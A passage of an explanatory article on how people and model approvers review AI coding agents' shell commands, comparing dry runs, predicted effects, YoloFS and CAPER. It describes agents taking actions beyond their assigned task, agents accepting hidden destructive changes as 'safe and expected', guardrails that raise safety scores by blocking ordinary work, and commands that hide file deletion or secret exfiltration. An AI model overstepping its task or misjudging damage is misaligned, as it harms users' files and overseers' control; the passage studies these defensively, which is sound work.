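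Stating the consequence may help beyond giving people the log, but this is less certain. After adjustment for differences between scenarios and other factors, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Only 20 people saw each kind of prompt. Half the requests were unsafe, which probably kept participants more alert than they would be during a day of mostly harmless commands.

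The explanations in this experiment were correct, and they came from a program that recorded what the agent had done, not from the agent's own description. In a separate test without participants, the program detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A deployed version would therefore give no warning for about one violation in nine. Hossain and colleagues didn't test what people do when an explanation is missing or wrong.

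A person can also understand a request and still approve something the agent shouldn't do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands and travel. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time.

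The rate varied widely between actions. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Many probably thought the call was useful, so approving it was a failure of review only if the agent had no authority to go beyond its assigned task. In another group, a model reviewed the actions first and sent all seven actions to the user. People still approved 46.1% of them, so detecting a questionable action does not ensure that it is blocked when a person makes the final decision.

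#### Explanations of shell commands

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) built RACONTEUR, a model to explain shell commands, particularly malicious ones, to security analysts. It describes each part of a command, summarises the whole and names the attack technique the command resembles. The team asked 52 computer science students to rate explanations that RACONTEUR and three general-purpose models wrote for 20 malicious and 20 harmless commands. For the malicious commands, the students rated RACONTEUR's explanations highest for helping them judge whether the command was dangerous.

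The students only rated helpfulness and didn't have to approve or refuse anything. In a separate test, GPT-3.5-Turbo classified commands correctly 81.8% of the time when it had RACONTEUR's explanations, more often than with explanations from the other models, so RACONTEUR's explanations carried useful information, at least for another model. The students liked detailed, well-organised answers with explicit warnings, but a detailed, well-organised explanation can still be wrong.

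### What if the explanation is wrong?

General-purpose models can give mistaken or invented explanations when a command is complicated or unfamiliar, as Deng and colleagues point out. Suppose an approval prompt shows this caption and command:

```
Copy the notes into the backup folder
mv notes/*.md backup/
```

The `mv` command moves files, so the notes will no longer be in their original folder. A user who knows this can catch the error, but only by reading the second line after the first has already shaped their expectations. There may be no published experiment on how often a wrong explanation of a shell command leads people to approve it, but studies of other tasks suggest it would happen often.

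*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of the answers people accepted that were wrong. Participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct, with something at stake to give them a reason to think. They accepted more answers when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards, and many of the answers they accepted were wrong.

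*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at how often people switched from their own first choice to the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a text explanation, participants without AI experience switched 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with experience. But experienced participants who saw bar charts followed the wrong suggestion 59.0% of the time.

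A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's work. People missed small but important errors when they were given an ordinary list of steps and summaries. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

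An explanation is safest when the approver can check it against something else. With `mv`, the approver can see from the command that the caption is wrong. If the command were `./today.sh` and the caption said "Print today's date", the approver couldn't tell from the prompt whether the caption was wrong, and would have to open the script or find out what it does when it runs.

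## Does showing a command's effects work better than showing its text?

An approver needs evidence of what `./today.sh` does to check whether the caption "Print today's date" is accurate. Some programs offer a dry run, which lists what they would do without doing it. A model can also read the files involved and predict the effects, or the harness can run the command in a copy of the workspace and record what changes. Running the command gives the strongest evidence. In the most direct comparison so far, it was the only method that stopped most harmful commands without blocking many harmless ones. But it means running code that nobody has approved, so any damage must be confined to the copy.

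### Dry runs

In make, the dry-run option is `-n`. For the two Makefiles from the earlier example, it prints this:

```
make -n clean      in project A
    echo rm -rf build

make -n clean      in project B
    echo rm -rf src .git
```

The dry run shows the difference between the projects at almost no cost. According to GNU, it even prints lines that make normally hides.

It isn't a guarantee that nothing will happen. The make manual, in the copy at manpagez's *Instead of Executing Recipes*, explains that make still executes some of a project's commands with `-n`, including any it needs to update other makefiles that the main one includes. A project can also mark a line with a plus sign so that it always runs:

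```
clean:
	echo rm -rf build
	+echo "this runs even in a dry run"
```

Projects have honest reasons to do this. A user on a GNU mailing list (GNU, 2022) reported a broken dry run in which make skipped the step that creates a log folder but still ran a line that writes a log there. The reply was that make can't do any better, and that people who write complicated makefiles have to allow for the dry-run option, `-n`, themselves.

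A dry run also doesn't show what the programs it would start will do. If the Makefile runs `python3 tools/lint.py`, `make -n` prints that line but not what the Python file does. Nor does a preview include the effects of earlier previewed steps. If project A already has an up-to-date program in `build/`, running `make -n clean` and then `make -n` reports that there is nothing to compile, because the first preview deleted nothing.

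PowerShell's equivalent is `-WhatIf`, which prints a line naming the operation and the file. Microsoft's *Everything about ShouldProcess*, a guide for people who write PowerShell functions, advises passing the setting explicitly to the commands inside a function, because some may not inherit it. A command that doesn't receive the setting carries out the operation.

A program has a dry run only if its author wrote one, and `./today.sh` doesn't have one. Dry runs are a good first check for familiar tools such as make, but an approver can't rely on the dry run of a program they don't trust, because the program's author decides what it prints.

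### Effects predicted by a model

A world model, which predicts what an action will do, doesn't need any support from the program being run. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes one that covers the terminal. The model uses a description of the computer, the earlier commands with their output, and the new command to predict what the terminal will display next. In one example, the description includes a nearly full disk, and the model is supposed to show a large Python package downloading normally and then failing to unpack.

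The Qwen Team built the model mainly for training agents, where it is useful to simulate conditions such as a full disk. This flexibility is a weakness when someone is deciding whether to approve a command, because the prediction depends on the description the model is given. If the description leaves out the Makefile, its prediction of what `make clean` will delete is a guess. Terminal output is also a poor record of effects. A `cp` command that overwrites Ana's notes prints nothing, so even a perfect prediction of its output would be blank.

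Other systems, such as *SafePred* (2026), predict an action's risks instead of its output and use the prediction to stop the action. According to an analysis of SafePred's failures, the effectiveness of such a guardrail is limited by the model's reasoning and the written safety policy.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether predictions help at all. Their agents did digital office-style work and simulated household tasks, not shell commands in particular. Some agents had no predictions, some could ask for one, and some had every eligible action checked and sent back for revision if the prediction was bad. These are the safety scores for the digital work, out of 100:

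| Model | No predictions | Could ask for one | Every eligible action checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

Compulsory checks raised the score for all four models here, but only one of the four completed more household tasks safely. The checks also made the agents process about six times as much text in the digital work and three times as much in the household tasks.

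Part of the gain depended little on whether the predictions were right. When the team replaced the explanations for Qwen3.5-27B with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its task completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that completes few tasks has few chances to do harm, so a safety score should be read alongside a measure of wrongly blocked work.

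### YoloFS: let the agent work, then review the changes

Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 incident reports, concluded that a system should record effects directly instead of inferring them from a command. Their system, YoloFS, is a layer between the agent and the user's files. When a command changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately. The agent's later commands use the new version, but the original stays as it was until the changes are committed. Only the user can commit them or discard them by aborting the session.

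After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake. The user reviews the overall result at the end.

Many developers already use git to undo changes, but git doesn't track files outside the project or files inside it that git is set to ignore, which often contain secrets. Git also stores its history in an ordinary folder that a command can delete, as `make clean` does in project B.

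Undoing doesn't help once a program has read a secret, so YoloFS has a setting, `ask`, that pauses a program when it tries to open a protected file and shows the user which file it is. In the `cargo build` example with the malicious dependency, the user would see a request to read `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, which is much easier to judge than the command `cargo build`. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses the request.

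#### Eight of 11

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents would notice hidden damage. They made 11 small projects, each with a routine command that also did something destructive. One command cleaned up build files but also deleted the README. The instructions did not tell the agent to look for damage.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In one of those eight, a lint command, which should only check or tidy code, deleted two files. The agent treated the deletions as unusual and went back to the previous snapshot.

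In the other three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be a normal part of deployment. An install script replaced the project's settings, and the agent judged the new ones to be "safe and expected". YoloFS still held these changes for the user to reject, but the test had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether a person would have noticed the problems the agent had dismissed.

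On 112 simple file tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and needed user input an average of 0.4 times per task. Claude Code alone succeeded 98% of the time and needed user input 0.9 times per task. Codex, which uses a sandbox, completed every task and also needed user input 0.4 times per task. The count for YoloFS includes permission requests but not the final review, which may take longer than answering a prompt.

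### CAPER: run the command, then decide

YoloFS relies on the agent that proposed a command to notice that it went wrong. Wu and colleagues, who devised the two-Makefile example, gave that job to a separate approver in a system called CAPER. For each shell command, it works like this:

1. The harness takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the project.
2. It runs the command there with the network off and a time limit. A tool called `strace` records what the programs ask the operating system to do, such as open a file or start another program. The harness holds back the command's output, so the agent doesn't see it yet.
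3. The harness condenses this record into a short effects report.
4. A model reads the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
5. If the answer is "allow", the harness keeps the changed files and gives the agent the output. If it is "block", the harness restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can look for another way.

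*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) points out that Docker, the usual container software, needs extra tools to return to an earlier point in a session, and that a full virtual machine often takes tens of seconds to start. CAPER's snapshots took about a third of a second. In total, the sandbox added about half a second to an allowed command and a second and a half to a blocked one. The model's decision took about three seconds, with or without the report.

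An allowed command runs only once, so the approver judges the run that takes effect rather than a preview that could differ from it.

#### What is in the report

The raw record is too long to read. In one test, the median record was 62.5 kilobytes, mostly routine activity such as loading libraries, while the median report was 0.9 kilobytes. The report lists lasting changes to files, attempts to use the network, printed output, and reads of files that usually contain secrets. If a changed file is small, the report shows its old and new text. If a program prints or sends something, the report also lists relevant files the program had read earlier. When there is too much to include, the report gives counts of what was left out.

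One agent proposed `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which looks like a check of the project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had read `.env`, printed 165 bytes and tried to connect to three addresses, and the approver blocked it. The approver could not have learned what the script did from the command or the user's request. The script changed no files, so a list of changed files would have been empty.

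### Observed and predicted effects on the same commands

To compare kinds of evidence, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks from 13 of the small projects from Zhong and colleagues. In each task, the user asks for something ordinary, such as deploying the project, and names the tool to run. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the user didn't mention. The harmful code is in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each task also has a safe version with a harmless tool. The team ran all 204 tools to confirm that they were labelled correctly.

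The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, and the approver was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Before anything ran, gpt-5.6-luna also predicted the command's effects by reading the command and the files it led to, up to three levels deep.

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Safe twins wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
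| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the approver predicted effects prevented at least as much harm as showing it observed effects. The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is four tasks versus eight, which could easily be chance in a single run. But the approver still blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins when given predicted effects, compared with one when given observed effects.

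The predictions failed most clearly on compiled programs, which the model couldn't read, and the approver blocked all of those twins. When the approver saw only the command, its choices followed the command's name. It blocked every twin that started with `./run.sh` or `./tool` but very few that started with `make go`, even though the tools they ran did the same things.

The 17.6% and 61.8% for the approver without effects add up to less than 100%. This does not contradict the earlier derivation about twins, partly because the first column counts damaged projects, not allowed commands, and the agent sometimes avoided the damage without help. The conversation also included output from earlier commands, so if the agent had already printed the script, the approver's input differed between the twins.

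When the team removed the old and new text of changed files from the report, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. The whole increase came from overwritten files, which are harder to spot in a list of files than deletions because only their size appears to have changed.

Surprisingly, the approver did best when it saw the observed effects and the command but not the user's request. Only one task ended in harm, and the approver blocked no twins. This is probably partly due to the test, because replacing source code with the comment `// removed` looks wrong whatever the user asked for. In ordinary work, whether a deletion looks wrong sometimes depends on the request.

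### How other systems did

Wu and colleagues ran six existing systems on the same pairs. They also used SABER, a set of 682 shell tasks where carelessly carrying out a reasonable-looking request can leak a secret, delete data or weaken a security setting. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models trained to judge safety.

| System | Harmful commands blocked | Safe twins blocked | Harm in the 102 dangerous tasks | Harm on SABER |
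|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approver | – | – | 71.6% | 19.7% |
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% | 69.6% | 15.0% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% | 94.1% | 18.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 14.7% | 15.7% | 62.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0% | 0% | 67.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% | 62.7% | 14.8% |
| YoloFS | – | – | 35.3% | 21.2% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 62.7% | 2.0% | 6.9% | 10.0% |
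| CAPER | 84.3% | 1.0% | 7.8% | 6.7% |

The five systems that judge text blocked harmful commands and their twins at almost identical rates, as the derivation predicts.

Auto mode did far worse here than in Anthropic's experiment, where the danger was visible in the command. The two tests also used different models. Wu and colleagues used gpt-5.6-luna as auto mode's classifier, so the 62.7% does not measure the product as Anthropic ships it. It can still be compared fairly with the 6.9% of tasks harmed under CAPER inside Claude Code, because both runs used the same agent and approver model.

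The YoloFS figures describe the files before any user had reviewed them, so a careful user could have gotten better results. The agent went back to a snapshot in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and only three of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it never went back. Some of the harm on SABER came from the agent sending out a secret, which restoring a snapshot cannot undo. Wu and colleagues' version of YoloFS blocked nothing, whereas the real system can ask the user before a program reads a protected file.

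On SABER, the agent completed 48.6% of the tasks safely with CAPER, down from 57.4% without an approver, and it more often declined a task or stopped to ask the user. Data destruction still occurred with CAPER in 14.3% of the tasks designed to provoke it, compared with 13.0% for auto mode.

Each system ran each task only once. For the dangerous tasks, the plausible range is about 4% to 15% for CAPER and 53% to 72% for auto mode, so luck probably doesn't explain the gap. I am less sure how far the result generalises, because the 102 tasks are variations on 13 tiny projects, and the team that built CAPER also built this test and revised SABER's scoring. Under SABER's original scoring, CAPER's rate was 9.0% instead of 6.7%, which was still the lowest.

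In a test by Zhao and colleagues, however, feedback from a real trial run in a sandbox helped one of their agents no more than a prediction did. The agent's safety score was 84.7 with trial runs and 85.1 with predictions, and it completed slightly less of its work with trial runs. The tasks weren't designed to hide harmful code behind an innocent command, so a trial run probably had less to reveal.

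### What a trial run can't settle

If a command emails a customer or uploads a key during the trial, restoring the files afterwards can't unsend the data. CAPER therefore keeps the network off and reports any attempt to use it, but this prevents some commands from working. Without a network or a stored copy of the packages, `npm install` fails while downloading and never reaches the install scripts that the approver needs to know about.

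Wu and colleagues suggest allowing connections to approved addresses such as package registries, or routing traffic through a recorder that returns placeholders. Both are reasonable compromises, but a program may behave differently when it gets a placeholder, and programs can also upload data to a registry, which is how Shai-Hulud spread.

*DeltaBox* (2026) explains that undoing only a command's file changes leaves running programs in a state that no longer matches the files. If a command edits a settings file and restarts a web server, rolling back the files restores the old settings, but the running server may keep using the new ones.

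The report also covers only one run, and a program that depends on the date or on chance can do something else next time. This matters a lot if the user relies on the report to approve the command permanently, but little if CAPER allows the command once, because the report describes that run. Likewise, if a command installs a git hook, the report shows the new file but not what the hook will do at the next commit.

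Malicious code may behave differently when it runs in a sandbox, and Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who try to mislead CAPER.

Even with a complete report of a command's effects, the approver still has to judge them correctly. When the team used a weaker model as the approver, showing it the observed effects reduced the share of harmless twins it wrongly blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The model no longer blocked so many commands indiscriminately, but it had not become good at recognising damage. Some evidence is also ambiguous. In one task, a database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes because the command had dropped three tables, and the approver correctly blocked it. But routine cleanup can also shrink a database without losing any data.

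The approvers in these tests were models. There may be no published experiment comparing people's decisions on shell commands with and without a report of observed effects. Fuller prompts helped the people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but people could easily stop reading effects reports too by the fiftieth one of the day.

### An approval request that shows effects

Suppose Ana asks an agent to remove the old build files and recompile project A. She has taken out the `echo`, so `make clean` really does delete the `build` folder. A harness that had run the command in a copy could show her this:

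```
You asked for     Remove the old build files and recompile.

Running the exact command `make clean && make` from `/home/ana/project-a` started `/usr/bin/make`, which followed the Makefile in that folder and started `rm`, `mkdir` and `cc`, the C compiler.

Files changed     Replaced  build/app       the compiled program
                  Deleted   build/old.log   not created again
                  Nothing outside build/ changed.

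Secrets           The command opened no files that usually
                  contain passwords or keys.

Network           No attempts to connect. The network was off.

The trial did not start the new `build/app`, so its behaviour is unknown. This was one run, and the same command may do something else if the Makefile changes.

                  Keep these changes     Undo them
```

The exact command stays at the top because a log should record it, and because it may contain steps that didn't run this time. The file list compares the folder before and after, so `build/app` appears as replaced even though the command deleted it and then made a new one. The request doesn't use the word "safe". Ana can see that the changes match what she asked for, except for a log file she may or may not want.

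In project B, without the `echo`, the first five lines would be the same except for the folder name. Further down, the request would list `src/main.c` and all of `.git` as deleted, and show that the second `make` had failed. Ana wouldn't need to know how Makefiles work to choose "Undo them".
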